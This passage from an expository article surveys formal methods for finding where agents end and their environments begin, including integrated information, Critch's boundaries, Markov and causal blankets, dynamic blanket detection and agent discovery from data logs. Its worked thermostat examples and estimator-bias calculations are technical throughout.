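Albantakis and colleagues applied the theory to a simulated agent that moves left or right in a small grid as blocks fall. It has to catch blocks of two sizes and avoid blocks of two other sizes, and it succeeds 97.7% of the time. Its brain evolved in simulation and has two sensors, three hidden nodes and two motors. The hidden nodes all influence one another, while the sensors only send signals to them and the motors only receive signals. Any group that includes a sensor or a motor therefore scores zero, and the border encloses only the three hidden nodes.

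Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the sensors and motors then technically belong to the environment. The method therefore keeps the agent's interior and discards its boundary. Adding the falling blocks and the agent's position to the graph could change the result again, because the agent's movements change what its sensors detect. This would close a loop through the world, as heating the room does for the thermostat.

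They also built each hidden node and motor from simple logic gates, for a total of 72 elements including the two sensors, and found less integrated information in this detailed description than in the coarse one. The 43 gates that make up the hidden nodes scored only 0.032, because cutting one connection between them directly affected just two gates, while in the coarse description the same cut also altered how several nodes jointly constrained one another. The search was not exhaustive, so a smaller group of gates or an intermediate level of description might score higher still and move the border inwards.

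Aguilera and Di Paolo examined systems too large for this sort of calculation. They used an infinite Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, in which each unit is up or down and tends to align with the units that influence it. An "agent" region influences itself with strength J_A, an "environment" region has no internal links, and each influences the other with strength J_C. Integrated information grows without limit as the system approaches its critical point, where the units begin to align collectively. This happens at

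J_A + J_C² = 2.

Near the critical point, the integrated information of the agent alone is proportional to J_A, and that of the agent and environment together is proportional to J_C², with the same factor in both. When J_C is 0.8, the critical point has J_A = 1.36 and J_C² = 0.64, so the agent alone is about twice as integrated as the combined system. When J_C is 1.2, J_A = 0.56 and J_C² = 1.44, so the combined system is about 2.6 times as integrated as the agent alone. The border therefore moves outwards when J_C passes 1, although the arrangement of the links stays the same.

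A second model had separate sensor and motor regions and an environment with dynamics of its own. The pattern was similar, with weak coupling favouring the agent and strong coupling favouring agent and environment together, except when feedback from motor to sensor was large. The method may therefore fail to separate an agent from surroundings it interacts with closely. Some would accept that result for a violinist and a violin, but it is a drawback in a method meant to tell an agent from its environment.

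These results also depend on a departure from the standard theory, which replaces elements outside the part under examination with noise. *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, a longer paper by Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), reports that this can produce spurious peaks away from the critical point, so they let the environment run normally. How the environment is treated during the measurement therefore affects which elements the measurement assigns to the environment.

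### Unity without agency

A unified system need not be an agent. High integration can show that a group of units holds together, but it gives no reason to think that the group is trying to bring anything about. Tanabe's cycle of three copiers scores well above zero, yet it has no sensors, affects nothing outside itself and would do the same thing whatever the consequences. Albantakis and colleagues require an agent, at minimum, to be an open system that exchanges information with an environment, and the closed cycle exchanges none.

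The implication also fails in the other direction. A controller that passes signals straight from its sensors through a series of layers to its motors has no internal feedback, so it scores zero however skilfully it acts. *A macro agent and its actions* draws on work by Albantakis and Tononi, who study systems that behave identically but differ in causal structure. In a theory of consciousness, the measure is meant to distinguish two such systems, and there may be good reason to do so. But someone searching for systems that could pursue a harmful goal would want to find both.

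## Dividing the boundary into sensing and acting parts

A two-way split shows which variables are inside, but not how the inside senses its surroundings or acts on them. The border around the thermostat's sensor, memory and actuator would have the same price if the two ends of the device exchanged roles. Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore divides the world into four parts:

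- the interior V, which Critch calls the viscera;
- the active boundary A, the part of the boundary that the interior mainly controls;
- the passive boundary P, the part that the environment mainly controls;
- the environment E, which is everything else.

The agent consists of V, A and P.

### Four missing arrows

Each of the four parts at one time step can influence any part at the next, so there are sixteen possible arrows. Critch's picture of a boundary leaves out four of them. A prime marks a part at the next time step.

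| From | To V′ | To A′ | To P′ | To E′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | yes | yes | no | no |
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| P | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| E | no | no | yes | yes |

The environment can affect the interior only through the boundary. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's idea, gives the example of light, which affects the brain through the eyes. In the other direction, other people learn what someone thinks from that person's words and actions, because they can't read the mind directly. The table also allows an arrow from the passive to the active boundary, so a reflex can bypass the interior.

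The thermostat chain fits this pattern once it has time steps. Suppose each arrow takes one minute and a fresh coin toss decides the weather every minute. Then the sensor is the passive boundary, the memory is the interior, the actuator is the active boundary, and the weather and the room are the environment. All four of the chain's arrows are among the twelve the table allows.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

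Real boundaries leak. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* mentions viruses in the air, which affect people in ways they can't control, and the faint fields that a brain gives off. Critch measures the leaks with two conditional mutual informations:

Infiltration = I((V′,A′); E | V,A,P)

Exfiltration = I((P′,E′); V | A,P,E).

Infiltration is the number of bits the environment adds to a prediction of the interior and the active boundary once the agent's present state is known. Exfiltration is the number of bits the interior adds to a prediction of the passive boundary and the environment once everything outside the interior is known. Both are zero if the four forbidden arrows are absent and the parts don't influence one another within a single step.

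Suppose the interior is a single bit that normally copies the passive boundary, but with probability 0.1 copies a bit from the environment instead. The environment's bit is an independent fair coin toss at every step, and the active boundary doesn't depend on it. An observer who knows only the agent's state can predict the interior's next value correctly 95% of the time, because half of the copied environment bits match the passive boundary by chance. The remaining uncertainty is h(0.05) = 0.2864 bits.

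An observer who also knows the environment's bit does slightly better. Half the time, that bit matches the passive boundary, and the interior's next value is certain. The other half of the time the two differ, and the uncertainty is h(0.1) = 0.4690 bits, which makes an average of 0.2345. The infiltration is therefore

h(0.05) − ½h(0.1) = 0.2864 − 0.2345 = 0.052 bits per step.

If the environment's bit already matched the passive boundary nine times out of ten, the same faulty mechanism would produce only 0.034 bits of infiltration, and zero if the two always matched. Like the other measures of information, infiltration depends on the chosen distribution over histories.

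Critch leaves open how to combine the values from many steps, but lists an average, an average that discounts later steps, and the maximum as options. Suppose that once in every 1,000 steps, somebody opens the thermostat's casing and sets the memory to a random bit from outside. If this always happens at the same known step, the infiltration at that step is 1 bit, so the maximum is 1 bit and the average is 0.001 bits. If it is equally likely at every step and nothing in the environment predicts it, each step has an infiltration of only about 0.00002 bits, because the breach is hard to distinguish from the memory's ordinary copying errors. The maximum is then no higher than the average, so it reveals very little about an unpredictable breach.

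Infiltration and exfiltration also depend on the length of the time step. If an observer reads the thermostat every two minutes instead of every minute, the weather can affect the memory through the sensor between readings. The present sensor reading then no longer accounts for the memory's next value, and the infiltration rises from 0 to 0.266 bits. The exfiltration rises by the same amount, because the memory has time to affect the room. The device is the same in both cases, so a leak measured with a longer time step may only reflect influence that passed through the boundary between readings.

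### Which labels leak

With one-minute steps, we can use the two measures to distinguish the sensor from the actuator, which is impossible with an unordered log of the chain. The table compares four ways of labelling the chain.

| Interior | Active | Passive | Environment | Infiltration | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| memory | actuator | sensor | weather, room | 0 | 0 |
| memory | sensor | actuator | weather, room | 0.278 | 0.919 |
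| weather, room | sensor | actuator | memory | 0 | 0 |
| sensor, memory, actuator | room | weather | none | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the sensor and actuator labels creates leaks in both directions. The weather then acts directly on the part of the boundary labelled active, and the memory acts directly on the part labelled passive.

The third labelling treats the weather and the room as the interior of an agent that senses the actuator and acts on the thermostat's memory through the sensor. This labelling has no leakage, because exchanging V with E and A with P turns the infiltration formula into the exfiltration formula. The measures can therefore show which way information flows across a boundary, but not which side is the agent. In a comment on Critch's post, Scott Garrabrant argues that the theory doesn't yet need to break this symmetry, but does need to track the two directions of flow. A procedure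 for finding agents will have to break the symmetry somewhere.

The last labelling in the table moves the boundary outwards until no environment is left, so there can be no infiltration. A search for the labelling with the smallest leaks would allow this one, just as an unrestricted minimum cut allows a lopsided partition, so the search needs seeds or a limit on the size of the parts.

Garrabrant also doubts that every boundary variable belongs to just one of the two kinds. He suggests defining the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing out of the interior, and the passive part as the smallest that contains all the information flowing in from the environment. The two parts could then overlap. A fingertip resting on a table would plausibly belong to both, since the muscles and the table each affect how hard it presses.

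Critch replies that one can first divide the boundary into fine-grained features and then assign each to whichever side controls it more. He proposes measuring control with the Shapley value, which averages what each possible influence contributes over every order in which the influences can be added. This rule can produce a tie. Suppose the landing light is a boundary variable, with one switch in the interior and the other in the environment. Whichever switch is added first contributes 0 bits and the second contributes 1, so each averages half a bit. The light then leaks 1 bit under either label, as exfiltration if it is called purely passive and as infiltration if it is called purely active.

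### When a decision rule describes the system

Critch models decision-making with a decision rule that takes the agent's present state (V, A and P) and returns probabilities for its next interior and active boundary. The rule leaves out the environment, which the true mechanism may also depend on. Critch assumes a measure of description error that is zero exactly when the rule matches the true mechanism in every state. If the error is zero, the environment makes no further difference to what the agent does next, so infiltration must be zero.

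One of the error measures he suggests is relative entropy, averaged over the situations that occur. With this measure, the connection becomes an equation:

average error of r = infiltration + D(r\*‖r),

where r\* is the rule obtained by averaging the true mechanism over the states of the environment, given the agent's own state, and D is the average relative entropy between the two rules. The second term vanishes when r equals r\*, so infiltration is the error of the best possible rule. For the leaky bit, the best rule predicts that the interior will copy the passive boundary with probability 0.95, and its error is 0.052 bits. A rule with a probability of 0.9, which forgets that some leaked bits match by chance, has an error of 0.076 bits.

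Conversely, zero infiltration guarantees that some exact rule exists, but only for the states that actually occur. If a modeller considers only a limited family of rules, such as neural networks of a certain size, that family may not include the exact rule.

Critch stresses that description error measures how well the rule predicts the system, not how good the system's decisions are. A stone, for example, has a simple rule that fits it closely. Critch's definition of a living system therefore also requires the interior and boundary together to make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going. If a thermostat's heating grew hot enough to melt its memory, the old rule would stop describing it. Critch calls the environment's counterpart to this rule a situation rule. It predicts P′ and E′ from A, P and E, and it works exactly when exfiltration is zero. If the situation rule keeps working,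 the environment remains hospitable, which Critch compares to the agent having a niche.

Critch intends the definition for AI safety, where he hopes that respect for the boundaries of people and of humanity could guide how AI systems behave. He distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. For example, two paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, may open their membranes to exchange DNA. Matter and information cross both boundaries, but Critch doesn't count this as a violation because each cell opened up in accordance with its own decision rule. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* equates violating a person's boundary with infiltration, but infiltration alone can't distinguish a violation from an exchange like this one.

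### Friston's blanket

The neuroscientist Karl Friston had already used a four-part division in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019). He starts from a Markov blanket that separates internal from external states, then divides the blanket into sensory states, which external states influence directly, and active states, which they don't. The thermostat's sensor is therefore sensory and its actuator active, as in Critch's division. A boundary variable that both sides influence would count as sensory for Friston, whereas Critch would ask which side controls it more.

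Friston's blanket and Critch's boundary impose different conditions. The usual condition for a blanket concerns a single moment. It requires

I(V; E | A,P) = 0,

with all four variables taken at the same time. Critch's measures concern the step from one moment to the next. A system can satisfy either without the other.

The leaky bit satisfies Friston's condition, because the environment's bit is new at each step and therefore independent of the interior's value at the same step. The infiltration is still 0.052 bits, because the environment's present bit may enter the interior at the next step.

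The thermostat can fail in the opposite way. Suppose the weather stays the same for a month, with cold and mild months equally likely, while the sensor's errors are independent from minute to minute. Infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, since all influence between the memory and the environment still passes through the boundary. But the memory holds the reading from a minute ago, which has its own error, so it provides evidence about the weather that the present sensor and actuator states do not. Given the boundary, the memory and the environment still share 0.132 bits, so the sensor and actuator are not a blanket by Friston's condition.

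Critch also rejects the assumption that a living system minimises free energy. He thinks many organisms settle for good-enough results instead of optimising, and that they persist because they keep themselves working as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise. This disagreement is about what happens inside the boundary, and either view is compatible with either definition of the boundary.

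### Why every partition has a causal blanket

In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) object that Friston's condition applies only to a single moment, treats the two sides symmetrically and rules out old memories like the thermostat's. They instead build the boundary from predictions over time. Their method doesn't require a steady state or assume that the present contains everything relevant about the past.

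The procedure for finding a causal blanket starts with any division of the variables into two sides, agent and environment. It groups together the agent's histories that give the same prediction for the environment's next state, whatever the environment's own history. The active variable records which group the agent's past belongs to, so it keeps every difference that affects this prediction and discards the rest. The same grouping applied to the environment's past gives the sensory variable.

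For the thermostat with new weather every minute, the device's past affects the outside only through the actuator's present state, so the actuator is the active variable. The outside affects the device only through the present weather, so the present weather is the sensory variable, while the physical sensor is inside the device. The causal blanket therefore consists of what each side passes to the other, which need not match the components an engineer would call the sensor and actuator.

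Rosas and colleagues prove that every division into two sides has a unique causal blanket. A blanket exists because histories can always be grouped by their consequences, even if each history ends up in a group of its own. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) makes the related point that one can always add explicit sensor and action variables between any two interacting processes without changing their joint behaviour, because the new variables only represent interactions that were already there.

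We therefore can't choose the border by checking whether a causal blanket exists. The thermostat's five variables can be divided into two groups in fifteen ways, and every division has a causal blanket. For example, the sensor and the room have a well-formed one if we treat them as an agent. The weather and the actuator influence this pair, so together they make up its sensory variable. Its active variable is the sensor reading, which the memory copies.

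Choosing the division with the smallest causal blanket doesn't pick out the intended border either. The blanket of that border contains 2 bits, one for the weather and one for the actuator. Splitting off the weather alone needs only 1 bit, since nothing influences the weather and only its present state matters to the rest. Rosas and colleagues instead grade a division by a synergy term, which indicates how well the division fits a perception-action loop. The theorem that guarantees a blanket applies equally to good and bad borders, so selecting a border takes a grade of this kind or some further requirement.

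### Is the blanket part of the world or of the model?

Many writers on the free energy principle have used Markov blankets to say where organisms and minds end. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that this confuses two ideas. A "Pearl blanket" is a set of variables in a statistical model, used for reasoning with the model. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary between a system and its environment. They argue that the success of Pearl blankets in statistics doesn't support claims about Friston blankets.

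In a thermostat, for example, the Pearl blanket of the memory consists of the sensor and the actuator. If the modeller adds a variable for the wire between the sensor and the memory, the blanket becomes the wire and the actuator, although the device has not changed.

In an early version of the paper, Bruineberg and colleagues described a dilemma. Researchers can keep the original, modest concept of a Markov blanket, which has no consequences for where an organism ends, or they can add premises about which models capture the real structure of the world. If they add those premises, their conclusions about the organism's boundary depend mostly on the premises and little on the mathematics. The published version accordingly distinguishes two research programmes. In inference with a model, scientists use the blanket as a tool. Inference within a model treats the system itself as a model of its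 surroundings, with a literal blanket at its edge.

The journal published 35 commentaries alongside the article. According to one reply, the formalism indeed gives no single boundary, but this isn't a failure, because a general theory of agents shouldn't be expected to give one. On this view, relying on extra assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to think that the boundaries are mere tools. This argument has some merit, since a cell in a human body and the whole human may each be agents, and someone studying tumours has good reason to draw a different boundary from someone studying elections.

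Having more than one possible boundary is a problem, though, for a procedure that has to find agents unaided. Three of the labellings in the table had no leaks, but only one of them matches the device the engineer installed. Someone has to supply the assumption that picks it out, which is close to Bruineberg and colleagues' original point. The defence is strongest when that assumption is explicit and testable, such as a claim about which variables an intervention can change.

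*Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), another commentary, argues that living things, unlike machines, continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so neither organisms nor any model that captures what keeps them alive has a stable blanket. This objection to stable blankets is strongest if the boundary's variables describe particular molecules. A variable such as "the concentration of sodium just inside the membrane" can keep its role while the membrane's material is replaced. The objection is harder to answer for an organism that moves or divides.

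*The Emperor Is Naked*, the response by Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), still asks whether Friston blankets are anything more than Pearl blankets, what they commit a theory to and what they can explain. It ends by criticising the indiscriminate use of blankets and the free energy principle.

### Missing links don't guarantee independence

A system may not have a Markov blanket where its wiring suggests one. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, point out that the intuition linking blankets to wiring comes from networks without loops or time. Living systems are full of feedback and constantly consume energy, which keeps them out of equilibrium. Aguilera and Buckley argue that the resulting interactions make system and environment so widely dependent on each other that blankets occur only in unusual cases.

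The argument builds on *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021), which analyses weakly coupled linear systems with noise. These systems are simple enough to solve exactly, and the analysis shows that sparse coupling, where most possible links are absent, doesn't in general produce a Markov blanket.

A calculation with three fluctuating quantities shows why. The environment drives the boundary and the boundary drives the interior, with no direct link between environment and interior. Each quantity decays at rate 1, responds to its driver with strength 1 and receives independent noise of equal size, scaled so that the environment has a variance of 1. In the steady state, the boundary has a variance of 1.5. Its covariance is 0.5 with the environment and 0.875 with the interior. If knowing the boundary made the other two independent,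 their covariance would have to be

0.5 × 0.875 / 1.5 = 0.292,

but it is 0.25. The interior responds to the boundary's past as well as its present, and the present value of the boundary doesn't contain all of that past. The slow-weather thermostat failed for the same reason.

A system with feedback can still have a blanket. If four such quantities drive one another in a ring, with every link equally strong and weaker than the decay, opposite members are exactly independent once the other two are known. The passive and active boundaries therefore form a blanket between the interior and the environment, even though the ring is out of equilibrium because influence runs around it in only one direction. If the two links that touch the interior have a strength of 1 and the two that touch the environment have a strength of 0.5, the blanket fails slightly, leaving a correlation of about −0.01 between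 the interior and the environment after accounting for the boundary.

In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) responded to the technical analysis by deriving when sparse coupling leads to a blanket and when it doesn't. Their conditions cover linear and non-linear systems with a Gaussian steady state. They accept that blankets aren't guaranteed in general, and they leave testing whether realistic models meet the conditions to future work.

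*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) offers a bolder defence, arguing that blankets are rare or hard to construct in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones, which include most physical systems. Its sparse coupling conjecture is that every sufficiently large, sparsely coupled random dynamical system has a Markov blanket, and it cites a proof that many such systems have one with probability one. If the conjecture is true, counterexamples with three or four variables would not undermine the free energy principle for large systems.

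This defence creates the same difficulty for partitioning as the theorem on causal blankets does. If essentially every large physical system has a Markov blanket, including laptops, hurricanes and sand dunes, then finding one is no evidence that the thing inside it perceives or acts. If Aguilera and Buckley are right, a search that requires an exact blanket may reject real organisms. Measuring the leaks removes the need for an exact blanket, but somebody still has to decide how large a leak is acceptable, and neither Critch's definition nor Friston's sets a threshold.

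## Recovering boundaries from recorded data

For many systems, the only evidence is a log with one column per variable and one row per time step, and nobody can set a variable by hand. The column names can reveal the boundary. In *unsupervised agent discovery*, a LessWrong post, Gunnar Zarncke points out that a label such as "player1_position" already assigns its column to an agent. A procedure that works without labels also has to handle agents that don't stay in the same columns.

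### Agents that move

In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski (2023) reports an argument by Sam Eisenstat that unrolling a causal graph in time isn't enough to accommodate moving agents, even though it gives each place a separate node at every moment.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner moves along a row of floor tiles, going one tile each minute toward whichever side looks dirtier. The graph has a node for every tile at every minute. If the robot always moved right, its path from the start through the tenth move would consist of eleven nodes, and a Markov blanket could surround them. But its path depends on the dirt, so after ten moves it could be on any of eleven tiles. A set of nodes that contains the robot's path in every possible history needs at least 1 + 2 + … + 11 = 66 nodes. In any one history, the robot occupies only eleven of them, and the other 55 are bare floor.

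Watching which way the robot went doesn't help, because a Markov blanket is a property of the whole distribution over histories, not of one history. The modeller could instead create a node for "the robot at minute five, wherever it is". Demski objects that a modeller who can define such a node has already found the agent and no longer needs a blanket to find it.

John Wentworth replied in a comment that this uses too narrow an idea of a blanket. He argued that a blanket can be any random variable that makes one part of the world independent of another, including one derived from many nodes in the original graph. "The dirt beside the robot" is such a variable, since its value can be computed from the tiles in any history, although no particular tile holds it. Demski then marked his post as no longer endorsed and referred readers to the comment. Wentworth thought part of the argument still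 held, because the simplest setup lacks some account of where the agent is. Demski disagreed, arguing that someone can know that skin temperature and similar quantities form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

The reply preserves the definition but makes the search much harder. Ten on/off variables can be split into two groups in 511 ways, but one can derive 2¹⁰²⁴ on/off variables from them. Some derived variables are also useless as blankets. For example, given a variable that records everything about the inside, the inside is independent of the outside no matter which variables it contains.

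Demski's remaining doubt is about causal direction. Critch wants a boundary with inputs and outputs, which the arrows of a causal graph supply, but derived variables may have no clear arrows. Somebody could change "the dirt beside the robot" by sweeping the floor, which acts on the environment, or by picking up the robot, which acts on the agent. An intervention on the derived variable therefore has no definite effect until somebody specifies how to carry it out.

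The thesis *Formal Approaches to a Definition of Agents* looks for patterns, meaning particular values at particular places and times, instead of fixed sets of nodes. It counts a pattern as an entity if every part makes every other part more probable. If the robot is equally likely to go either way, it has a 1/4 chance of being two tiles to the right after two minutes. If it was one tile to the right after the first minute, the chance is 1/2. Each sighting therefore doubles the probability of the other, which gives a value of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The thesis scores a pattern by the lowest such value over all ways of dividing it into parts, so a single unrelated part brings the score down to zero. The robot's path to the left and its path to the right are then separate patterns, and neither has to contain the other's tiles.

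### Labels that change over time

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead label each measured element, such as a ball or a point on a fuse, as environment (S), boundary (B) or interior (Z) at every time step. An element's label can change over time. Three sets of hidden variables, s, b and z, summarise what the elements with each label are doing, and an element's label determines which set its measurements depend on.

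The hidden variables follow a linear rule. Each next value is a weighted sum of the present ones, plus a constant and noise, and the weights form a matrix with two blocks of zeros:

| | from s | from b | from z |
|---|---|---|---|
| to s′ | free | free | 0 |
| to b′ | free | free | free |
| to z′ | 0 | free | free |

The zeros prevent the environment and the interior from influencing each other within one step. Unlike Critch's scheme, the matrix doesn't divide the boundary into sensing and acting parts. Like infiltration, the zeros depend on the length of the time step. If every free weight is 0.5 and each set has one variable, fitting a log that kept only every second frame would require a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 where the model requires zero.

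A second matrix gives the probability that an element changes its label. It too has zeros between S and Z, so a food particle that enters a cell must be labeled as boundary for at least one time step on the way in. Because labels can change, an object can replace its material or travel through a fixed medium.

The blanket in this model is the boundary's whole path through time, not its state at one moment. The thermostat with month-long weather fails Friston's condition because its memory stores an old sensor reading. But the memory and the weather are independent given the complete record of the sensor and actuator.

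Beck and Ramstead stress that a blanket shows only one possible way to divide a system. Every element has a blanket at every moment, so they add simplicity as a further criterion and look for the labels that give the most compact description of the whole system. The fitting procedure repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the probability of each label for every element at every time, using the current estimates of the hidden variables.
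2. Use those labels to estimate the paths of s, b and z.
3. Update the weights, the noise levels, the label-change probabilities and the rules that connect hidden variables to measurements.

For each experiment, Beck and Ramstead ran at least ten fits of 50 training epochs each. They kept the fit with the highest evidence lower bound, a score that rises with closeness of fit to the data and falls with complexity.

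The first test of the dynamic algorithm used a simulated Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a swinging ball at one end knocks out the ball at the other. An earlier method, which assigned fixed labels based on the forces between the balls, always found one object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The dynamic algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the resting balls as the environment. It labelled balls as boundary only during the brief collisions, so most of the time the boundary contained no balls. The second most common result made the resting balls the boundary, with the object swinging on one side and the environment on the other. Both descriptions make sense, so a procedure that has to return a single boundary needs a reason to choose between them.

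The burning fuse is a better test of a moving boundary, because the flame travels while the fuse stays still. The algorithm received fuel, oxidiser and temperature readings from 200 points on the fuse at 800 moments, for 200 simulated flames. It usually labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the reaction zone as its boundary. When one flame went out, the object disappeared from the labels. The hidden variable for the interior tracked heat release, and the one for the environment tracked the flame's position. Some fits labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object instead, but these scored lower.

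In the other two experiments, the labels seem to mark changes over time more than borders in space. The Lorenz attractor is a chaotic system whose state circles one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. The algorithm had only one moving point to label, and it labeled that point as object near the left lobe, environment near the right lobe and boundary in between, so the boundary does not surround the object. The last experiment used Particle Lenia, a relative of Lenia made of moving particles, in which a disordered cloud gathers into a cell-like shape. The algorithm used five of the eleven objects it was allowed: the disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. The simple and complex membranes are stages of the same membrane, so an agent that matured during a recording might appear in the results as several agents.

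Beck and Ramstead compare these results with human intuition rather than a numerical standard. They also warn against using the fitted models for prediction. The linear rule treats every non-linear effect as noise. Their implementation also lets labels change independently of the hidden variables, so without new data the probability of each label soon becomes about the same for every element.

Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, applies the method to product design and notes that it finds the blanket the data best support, with no guidance about what the blanket should mean or do. This is a shortcoming for designers, so he adds penalties for missing a functional target, such as a comfortable outside temperature for a cup. In one simulation, 30 points on a cup gave almost identical readings, so the data alone could not locate the boundary. Adding the requirements for an espresso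 cup produced a boundary of six points, and adding those for a travel mug produced a boundary of three, with all five runs agreeing in each case.

Possati presents the simulations as an illustration of his theory, not a validation. His program assigns each point by its average reading over time, so the simulations hardly test the dynamic part of the method. They do show that agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence for a boundary, because an assumption built into the procedure can produce the same result every time.

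### Clustering and testing

Zarncke's method looks for agents more directly. It takes an unlabelled log and proceeds in five steps:

1. Discard variables that show too little activity.
2. Group the rest into N clusters, using the mutual information between them.
3. Test whether each cluster satisfies a blanket condition, up to a tolerance ε.
4. If the tests fail, reduce N, which merges clusters, and return to the second step.
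5. Label the variables in each cluster as sensory, active or internal, and all others as external.

In Critch's notation, the condition amounts to

I(V′; E′ | V,A,P) ≤ ε.

Under Zarncke's condition, the agent's next interior state should carry almost no information about the environment's next state once the agent's present state is known. This is weaker than a limit on infiltration, which compares the agent's next state with the environment's present one. The leaky bit has an infiltration of 0.052 bits but still passes with a value of zero, because the environment's next coin toss is independent of the last.

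Zarncke tried the program on simulated agents, which were simple state machines in a shared environment, and describes three failures. In one, agents that interact or share resources soon merge. Each leaks information to the other, so their separate clusters fail the test and the program joins them. A higher tolerance for leakage would keep them apart, but the program could then also accept a boundary through the middle of a single device. Zarncke suggests that a real agent's boundary lies where the agent can have an effective policy for turning inputs into outputs, even if that boundary leaks.

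Devices that behave identically also end up in one cluster, as when several solar panels respond to sunlight in the same way. The blanket test can't expose this error, because a group of well-shielded devices is itself well shielded. Zarncke found the result counterintuitive at first but came to think that it made sense. Still, a single cluster is less useful to somebody who needs to know which panel to disconnect.

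The third failure concerns variables that rarely change. A switch that is on in one reading out of 1,000 has an entropy of only 0.011 bits, which gives the clustering little information to use. The program could therefore place an emergency shut-off outside the device it controls. Zarncke redesigned the simulated state machines to avoid rare changes, so the program's successes come from agents without such variables. He suggests that a practical version should flag these variables instead of classifying them.

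The log must also include the agents' internal variables and any hidden common causes, and the agents mustn't change during the recording. A system that learns a new policy after the recording ends may no longer have the boundary recovered from the log. Zarncke doesn't claim to have an algorithm that finds agents in real-world data. The Foresight Institute's profile *Gunnar Zarncke* lists the work as a 2026 project to help regulators detect agents without relying on descriptions from the agents' designers.

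### Sampling error

A finite log contains chance patterns that look like dependence. The usual estimate of mutual information puts the observed frequencies into the formula as if they were the true probabilities, and on average the result is too high. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) proves that, for variables with k and m states and N independent samples, the leading part of the error is

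(k − 1)(m − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

The formula follows from the bias of entropy. A sample tends to look less varied than its source, so the entropy of a variable with k states comes out too low by about (k − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, a result that *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022) credits to Panzeri and Treves. Mutual information adds the entropies of the two sides and subtracts the joint entropy, which has km states and therefore the largest error. The combined error is proportional to

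−(k − 1) − (m − 1) + (km − 1) = (k − 1)(m − 1).

For a border, k and m are the numbers of joint states on the two sides, so the error depends on how the border divides the variables. With ten on/off variables and 10,000 samples, the error is smallest when the border separates one variable from the other nine.

| Variables on each side | (k − 1)(m − 1) | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 511 | 0.037 bits |
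| 2 and 8 | 765 | 0.055 bits |
| 3 and 7 | 889 | 0.064 bits |
| 4 and 6 | 945 | 0.068 bits |
| 5 and 5 | 961 | 0.069 bits |

If all ten variables are independent coin tosses, every border has a true value of zero. The estimates scatter around the values in the table by only about 0.003 bits, so a search for the lowest estimate will almost always split off one coin. The bias can also reverse a real difference. If the true loss is 0.020 bits for an even split and 0.040 bits for cutting off one variable, the estimates will average about 0.089 and 0.077 bits, and the search will tend to choose the wrong border. Minimum cuts already tend to isolate weakly connected variables, and sampling error strengthens this tendency.

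*Ranking by Dependence* (2012) addresses the same problem in comparing pairs of variables with different numbers of states. The simplest remedy is to subtract the expected bias from each estimate, which restores the right order in the example. But *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) cautions that the bias formula holds only when every possible state occurs many times. Ten variables have 1,024 joint states, so 10,000 samples average about ten per state. With twenty variables split evenly, reducing the bias to the same 0.069 bits would take about 11 million samples.

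*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), which measures information in artificial neural networks, shows what happens outside that range. The correction averaged 0.114 bits where the samples covered the states well, less than the variation between training runs, but 3.739 bits where coverage was poor. There it pushed some estimates as low as −3.169 bits, although mutual information can't be negative. Other corrections failed less obviously in the same conditions.

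The correction also depends on the number of joint states, which can be hard to count. If three heaters follow a signal without error, they have only two joint states, all on or all off. The general formula, counting eight, would subtract 7/(2N ln 2) bits from the information they share with the signal. The uncorrected estimate is already too low by 1/(2N ln 2) bits, so the correction makes it worse. Counting only the states that appear in the log solves the problem here, but in general it misses possible states that haven't yet occurred.

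Zarncke's tolerance also has to allow for sampling error. For each of the thermostat's eight present states, the blanket test compares the next state of the memory, which has two possible values, with the next state of the weather and room, which has four. The bias is therefore about 8 × 1 × 3 / (2N ln 2) bits, or 0.0017 bits for 10,000 samples. With a tolerance of 0.001 bits, the test would usually reject the thermostat's real border, even though no information leaks through it. So a fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the log gets shorter or the agent gets larger.

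### Checking a recovered border

Shuffling one side of the log against the other destroys any real dependence between them and leaves only the bias. Each side's columns must stay together to preserve the dependence within that side. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, a study of brain recordings, estimated the bias as the average over 100 shuffles. It counted a result as significant only if the real value exceeded the largest shuffled one.

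If the two sides of a border are independent, the measured value exceeds all 100 shuffled values by chance about once in 101 tests. A search over all 511 two-way divisions of ten independent variables would therefore produce about five false alarms. The test is normally used to detect high values, but a border search looks for low ones. A value no higher than the shuffled ones may mean that the two sides are independent, or that the log is too short to reveal their dependence.

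Time series need extra care because neighbouring rows resemble each other. A year of readings taken every minute has 525,600 rows, but if the weather changes only once a month, they contain twelve independent weather states. Shuffling the rows individually would treat them all as independent and make chance agreement look significant. Shifting one side of the log by a long interval preserves the order within each side and gives a fairer comparison.

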